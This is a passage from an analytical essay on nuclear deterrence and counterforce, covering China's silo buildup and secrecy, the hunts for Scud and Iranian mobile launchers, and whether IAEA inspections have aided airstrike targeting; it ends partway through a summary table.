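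These inputs were uncertain too. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 warheads as of May 2023, more than Wu's plutonium figures would allow. China may have made more plutonium in the meantime, or the earlier estimates may have been somewhat wrong. But the estimates would have to have been much further off for China to have had 3,000 warheads in 2011.

### Arguments over secrecy

American and Soviet negotiators agreed to exchange the coordinates of their missile sites, but Wu says that from the Chinese perspective, publishing silo locations would weaken deterrence. Lo reported in the South China Morning Post in 2020 that Fu Cong, head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, defended "some ambiguity" about the arsenal as a response to hostile American policies. On a panel described by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Chinese general named Yao connected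 secrecy to the country's small arsenal and its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A state that has made this promise has more need to hide its weapons, because enough of them must survive a first strike for it to retaliate.

Chinese officials also argue that intentions matter more than numbers. They say that China is already open about the most important thing, the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons, and that the states with the largest arsenals should disclose them first. Wu collects these statements in a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016). An opponent may find their argument unconvincing, since building missiles takes much longer than breaking a promise about their use.

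Wu (2019), in *Trilateral arms control initiative*, says that inspections like those in American-Russian treaties would undermine a deterrent that relies on concealment and mobility. But he attributes China's general lack of openness to political and cultural tradition, and thinks China could disclose substantially more without harming its security. Both claims can be true if the dangerous information is mainly about where the weapons are. An attacker who knew the total number of warheads would still not know which tunnel to bomb, but would know when it had found them all.

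Much of the information China tries to conceal about its missile forces becomes public. In December 2010 a local news report from Shaoguan, in southern China, described city leaders visiting Unit 96166, which had just arrived. Foreign analysts already knew that this unit was a missile brigade, so the report revealed its new base. In 2014 a progress report on the website of an environmental monitoring office in Shaanxi province mentioned the DF-41, a missile whose existence no official body had confirmed.

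American critics say secrecy makes a crisis more dangerous and an arms race more likely. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, finds that uncertainty about the arsenal's future has led to worst-case assumptions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) warns that uncertainties created by the buildup raise the risk of accidental or unforeseen nuclear escalation in a regional war. Dispersal could create this risk, because launchers leaving their tunnels to escape an attack would look much like launchers leaving to carry one out.

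The Karber affair supports the critics' argument about worst-case assumptions. Wu, who considers the high estimates baseless, says that suspicions of a hidden arsenal have led some foreign scholars to oppose further cuts in their own countries' weapons. But worst-case assumptions had also protected China in the 1970s, when foreign analysts overestimated a force that its own crews could barely operate. When rivals overestimate a small force, they have less reason to attack it but more reason to arm against it, and its owner cannot separate the two effects.

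### Fixed silos after decades of hiding

In 2021, researchers outside government used commercial satellite images to find three fields where China was building more than 300 missile silos. China had spent decades hiding far fewer missiles, and it did not acknowledge the new sites. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* asks why a country that had sought mobile missiles for two decades would invest in silos.

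China's new silos can protect the rest of its force by using up an attacker's warheads. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the number of new silos at 350 by the 2030s. Aiming two warheads at each would take 700. The New START treaty capped American deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, and CSIS assumes the United States would hold half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. That would leave about 775 for China, with only about 75 left after the silos for mobile launchers, submarines and bomber bases. Using one warhead per silo would free 350 more, but at a 90% success rate about 35 silos would survive.

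China would not have to fill every silo to get this benefit. Good Authority raises the possibility of a "shell game" in which only some silos hold armed missiles. As long as Beijing kept secret which ones were loaded, an attacker would have to strike every silo. Chinese strategists have also worried increasingly about losing their missiles to a non-nuclear attack. The silo fields lie too far inland for American conventional missiles to reach, so an attacker would have to use nuclear weapons.

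Silos would add more to China's ability to retaliate if their missiles could launch before incoming warheads arrived. The Pentagon says China is adopting this practice, called launch on warning, for at least part of its force. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American weapons programs might push China to enlarge its force or adopt such a posture. Launching on warning would save missiles that an attacker had already located, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. CSIS counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit, and some Chinese officials have said that launching on warning would violate China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

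CSIS reran Wu's model on China's forces in 2025 and on a projected force for 2035. In the model, if China does not launch on warning, no silos survive an American strike in 2025, and at most two or three silo-based missiles survive in 2035, even if China fills its silo fields. Few mobile missiles survive an attack in peacetime. If China has put them on high alert, an American strike in the 2030s could leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

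That is a small number for such a large buildup, but 30 warheads of 425 kilotons each would still devastate American cities. CSIS itself says it would be dangerous for Washington to try to exploit the advantage. Missile defense makes the small number more worrying for Beijing, because interceptors that could never stop a full-scale attack might stop 30 warheads. Wu said in 2013 that his threshold applied only without missile defenses, and that neither government knew what the threshold would be with them.

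Survivability probably does not explain the whole program. *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development* (Logan and Saunders, 2023) tested six explanations against public evidence and found strong support for three. China may want a more secure ability to retaliate, the status of a great nuclear power, or an arsenal that would deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. The paper found the least support for the explanations that China was seeking nuclear superiority or preparing to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. In May 2026, Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reported that the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao thinks the buildup came largely from a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

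Beijing's silence about the silos is hard to understand if it wanted to look stronger. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) quotes Zhao, who argues that if American weapons had been the main reason for the buildup, China could have said so and put pressure on Washington. Officials may have felt no need to announce silos so visible from orbit, or they may have kept quiet out of habit after secrecy no longer served a military purpose, as Wu's remarks about political tradition would suggest.

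By 2026 China had a much larger force than the one Wu modeled, though most of it was still on land. It had about 290 warheads in 2019 and more than 500 by 2023, and was projected to have more than 1,000 by 2030. It also had six missile submarines. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* calls these submarines a credible deterrent, but the institute's article on the exchange model says they are so noisy that they probably would not survive.

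A larger force could make some openness less risky, as Khrushchev seems to have concluded by 1963. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Wu has more recently argued that China may be entering a "new era" in which it is confident enough in its arsenal to discuss measures to reduce nuclear risk. China had previously seen most of these measures as a threat to its ability to retaliate. In the white paper, its first on arms control in 20 years, China still insists that nuclear transparency must be voluntary.

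## The hunts for mobile launchers in Iraq and Iran

Wu's exchange model depends on an estimate of how often an attacker would spot a launcher outside its tunnel. Nobody has measured this rate against a nuclear power, because no state has attempted a disarming strike on one. The nearest evidence comes from air campaigns against conventional missiles. In 1991 an American-led coalition hunted Iraqi launchers for six weeks and could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any. Israel and the United States did much better against Iran in 2025 and 2026, but by their own estimates many launchers survived, and Iran dug out others that the bombing had buried.

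### Iraq, 1991

The coalition began bombing Iraq on January 17, 1991. Its planners hoped that heavy attacks on fixed launch sites in the opening hours would largely stop Iraq from firing Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles at Israel. But Iraq relied entirely on mobile launchers, and many of them had probably left their bases by the end of August 1990. The fixed sites in effect served as decoys, and the first missiles hit Israel the night after the bombing began.

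The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's study of the campaign (excerpted on PBS Frontline's *weapons* page), counted roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraqi missile targets over 43 days. Nearly half hit fixed sites or possible hiding places, such as culverts and highway overpasses, and about 30% hit factories and other infrastructure. Only about 215 were reported attacks on mobile launchers. Aircraft flew roughly 1,000 more patrols in search of Scuds but bombed other targets instead.

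Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. Iraq probably had only about 30 when the war began, and at least 19 survived. The Survey said aircraft might have destroyed a few but could not confirm any. UN inspectors also found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

Most of the crews had hit something, but it was usually a decoy or a vehicle that looked like a launcher on radar and infrared sensors. On January 30 American commanders showed reporters a video of an aircraft attacking what they said were at least three launchers, but the vehicles were probably fuel trucks. Inspectors on the ground could not tell Iraq's best decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

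The Air Force had some warning of this problem. In late 1990 it sent strike aircraft to look for a real Scud launcher at night, and the aircrews found it almost impossible to see even when they had its exact coordinates. Iraq fired more than 80% of its Scuds at night. Iraqi launch crews spent much less time setting up than American analysts expected, mostly avoided radio and drove away within minutes. Aircrews on patrol saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases. A launcher could travel five miles in ten minutes, so an aircraft that arrived ten minutes after it drove away had 78 square miles to search.

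The hunt may still have reduced the number of launches. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week (4.7 a day) and 55 over the remaining 36 days (about 1.5 a day). Its average weekly rate was about 35% lower than in 1988, when it bombarded Iranian cities without facing a comparable air campaign. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought the slower pace of launches was a better measure of success than damage reports, which gave a confused picture. But the pace increased again toward the end of the war. On February 25 a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 people.

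Suppressing launches means making an opponent fire fewer missiles by destroying launchers, blocking their exits or frightening crews into staying hidden. Fewer launches helped the coalition, which mainly wanted to keep Israel from entering the war, and Israel stayed out. A state planning a disarming strike needs much more, because a campaign that cut launches from five a day to one would have been a catastrophic failure if Iraq's Scuds had carried nuclear warheads.

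An attacker with nuclear weapons, however, would not need to locate each launcher so precisely. In 1991, pilots who were told that a Scud had just been launched from a particular square mile usually still could not find the launcher. By Glaser and Fetter's figures, a one-megaton bomb wrecks vehicles across nearly five square miles, so the same report would be enough for a nuclear strike that arrived at once. If the launcher had ten minutes to drive away, it could be anywhere within 78 square miles, and covering that area would take about 20 such bombs.

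### Better sensors and agents on the ground

In their summary for the Belfer Center, Lieber and Press argue that the United States now has much better equipment for the problem it faced in 1991, including improved radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors. It can also collect a wider range of signals for long periods and process them quickly enough to send commanders useful information.

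Radar satellites help because they can take images at night and through cloud. Drones can circle over an area for hours, and an armed drone can attack as soon as its operators recognize a target. Faster data processing shortens the delay between a sighting and a strike, and software can search far more images than human analysts can. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes launchers and the forces that hunt them as evolving together, so a better sensor gives the missiles' owner a reason to change how the crews hide.

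Agents on the ground can also find targets, or carry weapons close to them, without complete overhead surveillance. Before attacking Iran in June 2025, Israel spent years penetrating the Iranian military and smuggled strike drones into the country. That same month, after 18 months of preparation, Ukraine launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia and hit about 40 aircraft, including long-range bombers. The bombers were parked in the open at air bases, so the attack is better evidence of the danger of smuggled drones than of the difficulty of finding a moving launcher.

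### Iran, June 2025

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's missile forces along with its nuclear sites. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in later waves. CSIS reports that Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles.

If the claim about launchers is right, Iran had about 360 before the attack and 240 afterward, more than enough to repeat its opening waves. The loss of launchers then cannot fully explain the smaller salvos. Israel also struck storage sites, which may have cut crews off from their missiles, and some crews may have stayed hidden because aircraft were watching for them. Iran may also have been saving missiles.

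CSIS considers Israel's campaign against Iran's missile launchers a closer guide to a disarming strike than the Scud hunt. It cites Long and Green's argument that the intelligence and the stakes in 1991 were very different from those in a strike on nuclear forces. A government planning to attack nuclear missiles would study them for years, as Israel had studied Iran's missile force. The coalition had only a few months to prepare for Iraqi launchers that had already left their bases. Even so, Israel did not claim to have destroyed most of Iran's launchers.

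### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and destroying its ballistic missile force was one of their main objectives. Much of the force was in tunnel complexes that Iran calls "missile cities". By early April, the attackers had shifted their strikes to the tunnel entrances and the bulldozers that Iran could use to clear them, according to Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026).

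American and Israeli officials disagreed about what the bombing had achieved. American intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, including those that strikes had buried but not destroyed. Israel estimated that 20 to 25% were operational, because it excluded launchers shut inside tunnels. If the two governments otherwise agreed, between a quarter and a third of Iran's launchers were probably buried or out of reach. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called CNN's report of the American estimate "completely wrong", according to an article carried by the American television station KQ2.

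According to a senior Western official, Iran was still firing 15 to 30 ballistic missiles and 50 to 100 drones a day at targets across the region. American officials believed it was holding missiles and launchers in reserve so that it could keep threatening its neighbors after the war. If so, the daily rate understates how many missiles Iran could fire while under attack.

A ceasefire in April gave Iran time to clear the rubble. It soon regained access to much of its force, according to the American figures in *US Estimates Iran Has 70% of Pre-War Missile Stockpile, 60% of Launchers*. American assessments from early May went further, finding that Iran had kept about 70% of its mobile launchers, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. Iran had also regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz,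 which Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) says particularly alarmed some senior American officials.

| Date | Source of estimate | Launchers | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israel | 120 destroyed, a third of the force | no figure |
| Early April 2026 | American intelligence | about 50% intact, including buried ones | no figure |
| Early April 2026 | Israeli military | 20–25% operational, excluding buried ones | no figure |
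| Later in April 2026 | American officials | 60% accessible | 70% accessible |
| Early May 2026 | American intelligence | about 70% retained | about 70% retained |
| November 2026 | American intelligence | no figure | 1,500–2,500 |
| November 2026 | Israeli military | no figure | more than 1,500 |

All these estimates come from governments that were at war with Iran. The American intelligence figures are somewhat more credible than the public claims of victory because they contradicted the White House, but anonymous officials gave them to newspapers and may have had their own reasons for doing so. Iran had dug out some launchers, and analysts may also have revised their earlier figures, so the rise from 50% to 70% does not mean that Iran had built that many new ones.

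The agencies that made the November estimate had low confidence in its range of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, explained that such estimates can be very uncertain even with all the classified information. The same article says that even 1,500 missiles would be more than half of the stockpile Iran was thought to have before the war. Iran could build about 50 missiles a month, so some of those it had in November may have been new.

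Israel had a good reason to leave buried launchers out of its count. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance cannot fire that day, so blocking the entrance may protect people in Israel as much as destroying the launcher would. But a nuclear missile that emerges a month later can still destroy a city, and Iran reopened most of its sites along the strait after only a few weeks of ceasefire.

### Watching North Korea's roads

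*The New Era of Counterforce*, the 2017 article on which Lieber and Press's summary is based, examines how well modern sensors could watch North Korea's roads. The country's mobile missiles have to use them, so an attacker who could watch most of the roads might be able to find the missiles without searching the whole country.

A radar satellite sends out pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its path into an image. It views the ground at an angle, so a mountain can hide the road behind it. To calculate coverage, an analyst overlays maps of the roads and terrain, traces the satellite's line of sight on each pass, and adds up the stretches of road it can see. A constellation could eventually image almost every road and still miss a launcher that moved during the revisit gap, the time between one satellite's pass and the next.

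Lieber and Press conclude that North Korea's launchers are vulnerable to detection and destruction. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, calls the analysis impressive but thinks it could lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable mobile missiles are in general. He notes that Lieber and Press say in a footnote that the results cannot be applied directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

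Satellites that cover most roads may also miss many launchers. Suppose satellites can see 90% of the roads on each pass, one passes every 30 minutes, and a launcher needs 20 minutes to drive between hiding places. The chance that a satellite passes during the drive is two in three. If analysts recognize 80% of the launchers that appear in their images, their chance of spotting this one is 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 48%. This example also assumes that one sighting reveals where the launcher is going, which favors the attacker.

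If 20 launchers each move once and the satellites have a 48% chance of spotting each one, the chance of spotting them all is 0.48^20, or less than one in a million. Replacing the satellites with drones that watch the same roads continuously would raise the chance for each launcher to 72%, but the chance of spotting all 20 would be only about 0.14%. To have an even chance of spotting all 20, the attacker would need an almost 97% chance of spotting each one. An agent who knew all the hiding places could improve those odds far more than another satellite could.

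Closing the revisit gap to track mobile launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites. A 2021 estimate put the cost at a few hundred billion dollars, although cheaper launches may have reduced it since. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) questioned whether a proposed American radar constellation could follow China's DF-31 persistently, but also concluded that the DF-31s might not survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal.

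The owner of the missiles can also use the gaps between satellite passes. LaFoy showed in *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* that free software can predict when imaging satellites will pass overhead and what they will be able to see. North Korea could use such predictions to move its launchers between passes, or to display them when it wanted foreigners to notice. Drones are harder to schedule around, but they have to survive near or inside the country they are watching.

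Other countermeasures against radar satellites are cheap, and many are already available. Jammers can drown out the radar echoes, and metal reflectors can make an ordinary truck look like a larger vehicle. An attacker may respond to jamming by searching the affected area more closely, and may eventually recognize a decoy that never moves, but would have little time to do either when about to start a nuclear war.

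### How far Iran resembles a nuclear power

Conditions in the campaigns against Iran favored the attackers. Israeli and American aircraft could operate over Iranian territory to search for mobile launchers and return to tunnels they had already hit. CSIS says the United States could not count on controlling the air in a war with China, and without that control its drones and aircraft could not wait over an area for a launcher to appear. Because Russia is larger still, the road analysis also applies poorly there.

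Iran also had to keep firing its conventional missiles to do serious damage, and each launch exposed a crew to aircraft looking for a flash or a moving truck. A nuclear power under similar attack might need to fire only one missile to make its opponent regret the campaign. During the months of strikes against it, Iran continued to hit American bases and radar sites, and its attacks also reached data centers in the Gulf.

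Even an attack as successful as the Israeli estimate from April 2026, the most favorable to the attackers, would not disarm a small nuclear force. If 20 to 25% of a 20-missile force could still operate, four or five missiles would remain.

These figures could still understate the danger to a nuclear power. An attacker using nuclear weapons could destroy launchers that conventional bombs would miss. It could also strike by surprise while most launchers were still in their garrisons, where CSIS expects few Chinese mobile missiles to survive. Iran's experience is a better guide to what happens after launchers disperse.

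North Korea is the closest match to Iran because it is a small country whose opponents have far stronger air forces. CSIS counts about 15 to 20 missile operating bases there, nearly all in mountains. The mountains can hide launchers from radar, but they also leave crews with fewer roads to use. According to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), the country has more than 200 launchers for its short- and medium-range missiles, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. An attacker who did not know which launchers had nuclear warheads would have to destroy all of them.

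Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers, usually preferring to use conventional weapons, but none has done it. He attributes their restraint mainly to the weaker side's conventional forces, and also to alliances, norms and geography. North Korea has artillery within range of Seoul, so its opponents would have reason to hesitate even if they could find every missile.

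## Nuclear sites bombed after inspection, and sites bombed while hidden

Several states have bombed the reactors and uranium plants of countries they suspected of working toward a first nuclear weapon. Owners can't move these buildings as they can missile launchers, but they can hide them, bury them or try to convince other governments that they are harmless, which usually means letting in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the agency's safeguards, a state declares its nuclear facilities and material, and inspectors check that none of the material goes missing. A weak state might refuse inspections if it thought they would help an attacker choose targets. The most direct evidence on this comes from attacks on Iraq in 1981 and 1998, Syria in 2007, and Iran since 2025.

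### An inspected reactor and a hidden one

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France and built it at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. It declared the reactor and the fuel to the IAEA, whose inspectors last visited in January 1981 and found nothing missing. On June 7, before the reactor had started up, Israeli aircraft destroyed it. The inspectors knew the layout of the building and how much enriched uranium France had delivered, but Israel did not need their help to find the reactor. French and Italian firms had worked at Tuwaitha for years, and Iranian aircraft had bombed the site the previous September. No public evidence shows that inspection data helped Israel plan the raid.

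After the attack on Iraq's reactor, Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector, resigned and helped to justify the bombing by telling a US Senate committee that safeguards would not have stopped Iraq from secretly making plutonium there. Iraq's openness to inspection did not save the reactor, but it earned the country sympathy. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system.

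Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied the Iraqi program, argues that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined and secret one. Iraq kept admitting inspectors to Tuwaitha while it developed undeclared methods of enriching uranium. When the coalition began bombing Iraq in 1991, its target list contained only two nuclear sites, because concealment had kept most of the program off it. Inspectors uncovered more than twenty after the war, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey.

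Syria hid its reactor from the beginning. It built the plant with North Korean help in the eastern desert near Deir ez-Zor, disguised the building's outline and never told the IAEA. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside. According to David Makovsky in The New Yorker, Israeli agents copied them in Vienna from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, who was there for an IAEA meeting. Israel bombed the reactor on September 6.

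In April 2008 the White House said that Syria's cover-up had increased its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. It said Syria had carefully hidden the reactor, had not reported it as its treaty obligations required, and had hurried to bury the remains. President George W. Bush had wanted to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, but Prime Minister Ehud Olmert of Israel preferred to strike while Syria did not know that anyone had found it.

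Secrecy also left the reactor exposed once Israel had identified it. Syria had not surrounded the building with air defenses, which would have drawn attention to it. Syria could not easily complain about losing a reactor it denied having, and the Security Council did not condemn the attack.

### Spying through the UN inspections of Iraq

After the 1991 war, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear sites, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. Iraq submitted several declarations that it called complete, but inspectors kept finding gaps in them. Inspectors also monitored known factories with cameras. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff, and it depended on their photographs and codebreakers to find what Iraq was still hiding.

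UNSCOM began eavesdropping as part of this search. From 1996, some inspectors carried radio scanners to record the communications of the Iraqi security services that moved documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to remove him. Scott Ritter, an American who led many of these inspections and resigned in August 1998, said that Washington had taken over the eavesdropping that year and gave UNSCOM little of what it collected.

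In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence technicians had hidden listening equipment in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM eavesdrop but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government.

The United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets in Iraq between December 16 and 19, 1998, after UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was not cooperating. William Arkin, a military analyst, examined the target list for The Washington Post and counted only 13 sites connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. He counted 49 connected with the government itself, including palaces, the secret police and the guard units. Arkin concluded that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM had helped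 American planners understand this security apparatus well enough to attack it.

This is the best evidence that inspections have ever helped an attacker choose targets, but it is circumstantial. The United States also had satellites, spy planes and defectors, and nobody has published the files showing where the information on each target came from. If Arkin is right, the equipment and people Iraq let into the country did it more harm than its declarations about its factories.

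The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with a commission that put its inspectors on the UN payroll, a relevant precedent for proposals to inspect AI data centers. But Iraq did not let inspectors back in until November 2002. The US Senate intelligence committee later found that after inspectors left in 1998, American agencies had no human sources of their own inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programs. In 2002 those agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, partly over weapons that Iraq had once hidden but no longer had.

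### Natanz and Fordow

Natanz and Fordow were Iran's main plants for enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Outsiders had found both before any inspector entered. An Iranian exile group exposed Natanz in August 2002, and the IAEA first visited in February 2003. Iran told the agency about Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain, in September 2009. Days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching it for years, and they presented Iran's secrecy as a reason for distrust.

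Iran told the IAEA that it had built Fordow as a backup because other countries were threatening to bomb Natanz. The building would look the same whether Iran had hidden it in self-defense or to prepare for a bomb, so a government's interpretation would depend on whether it believed Iran.

By June 2025 inspectors knew a great deal about the Iranian program. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists 22 declared nuclear facilities. It estimates Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%. Iran's *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), a paper it gave to other governments, says the country accounted for a fifth of all the agency's verification work with only 3% of the world's nuclear facilities.

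Israel began bombing on June 13, and on June 22 the United States dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the preparation a few days later. An officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies underground targets, had first seen photographs of the Fordow construction site in 2009. He and a colleague spent the next 15 years studying the geology, the excavated earth, the power supply and the ventilation shafts. The bombers aimed down two of those shafts. By this account, planners could have chosen the aim points without help from inspectors. But if they had used IAEA records, Caine probably would not have said so publicly.

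Inspectors could still have supplied useful details, because they knew which underground halls held uranium-enrichment centrifuges and how many were running. The agency's quarterly reports contained much of this and usually became public, so an attacker could have read them without any leak.

The attackers chose targets by what each facility did. According to the IAEA, the June attacks affected eight of the declared facilities, including all three working enrichment plants, and left 13 untouched. Most of those 13 were small research reactors, laboratories and power reactors. The remaining facility was a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared it on June 12, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. Israel must have planned its campaign before then, so the declaration is very unlikely to have caused the attack.

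### Iran's accusation and the agency's answer

Iran began accusing the IAEA of helping its enemies before the strikes. In June 2025, Iranian sources told the news agency Fars that captured Israeli documents showed someone had secretly passed Iran's confidential communications with the IAEA to Israel, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. The following month, Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) reported Iran's accusation that the IAEA had disclosed information that made the Israeli attack possible.

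The accusations continued into late 2026. Iran claimed that earlier breaches of confidentiality had helped saboteurs attack inspected sites, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from the Iranian state news agency IRNA. In November its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to the country's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

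None of this proves that any IAEA document reached Israel and affected a strike. All the accusations come from Iranian officials or unnamed Iranian sources, who have an interest in blaming the agency. But they could still be true, because the IAEA's files are not secure. Days before the first strikes, Grossi accused Iran itself of having obtained agency files. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025), the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed highly sensitive agency documents several years earlier. If Iran could do this, Israeli or American intelligence probably could too.

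Grossi has also denied that his inspectors supplied a reason for the war. He told CNN in June 2025 that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. But on June 12, the day before Israel attacked, the agency's Board of Governors found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, partly because it had not accounted for nuclear material at undeclared locations. That finding did not authorize an attack, but it made one easier to justify.

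Iran has a better argument, which is that the United States could obtain inspection information without a leak. Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to protect confidential information but allow it to give specific information to its board, which includes the United States. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran said there was no solid guarantee that Washington would not use what it learned this way "for further attacks". It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. The reward suggests that Washington has questions it cannot answer by other means.

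The agency replies that danger does not cancel the obligation. In February 2026 Iran wrote that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". The agency had earlier offered to consider Iran's security concerns when arranging access, and it was willing to hold the design review for the new Isfahan plant in Tehran rather than at the site. But it still wanted inspectors to visit the plant afterward, which would reveal the plant's location.

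### Looking for the uranium

The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures covering every declared site. On November 20 the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium, including its location, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

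Inspectors nevertheless regained some access. By late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, but none of the bombed ones. The remaining undamaged facility was a power plant in the early stages of construction. Inspections stopped a second time when the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, in the war in which they also hunted Iran's missile launchers.

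The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), published in June, reports damage from the new attacks at several nuclear sites. Commercial satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 meters from the reactor at the Bushehr power plant. Iran says it had reported at least 17 waves of attacks on nuclear facilities between June 2025 and early April 2026. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, the Iranian ambassador, Najafi (2026), said that American forces bombed inspected facilities again in the summer. The Jerusalem Post's article, a Reuters report from November, says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since the first campaign. Iran and Reuters could both be right if the 2026 strikes were smaller, since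 none of the damage the IAEA listed was comparable to the attack on Fordow.

In the quarter before November 2026, IAEA inspectors visited only one site, Bushehr. Their last full information about the enriched uranium dated from June 2025, although the agency aims to check such material every month. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a significant amount was probably in the tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* also concludes that the stockpile probably survived the 2025 strikes.

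The missing uranium could supply about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The 440.9 kilograms, enriched to 60%, contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The Express Tribune (2026) gives the same number of bombs, based on the agency's calculations.

According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA also does not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, and Iran says the plant was attacked. Iran has disclosed that the plant exists but kept its location secret, which has made the agency more suspicious.

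An attacker would learn more from inspections now than before the war. When the United States and Israel attacked in June 2025, they already knew where the main plants were. They may not know today how much damage they did underground or where the uranium went. Iran would have to reveal both to satisfy the IAEA, which wants a report on each bombed facility and access to check it. An attacker could use the same information to decide whether and where to bomb again.

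In November, Iran, China and Russia said in a statement published in Press TV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026) that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended, with credible assurances that they would not return. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the IAEA's board that Iran was stonewalling and that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. The IAEA has asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

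### What the attacks can and cannot show

| Attack | Had the owner declared the sites? | Other ways to find them | Evidence that inspections helped targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Foreign contractors, earlier Iranian raid | None public |
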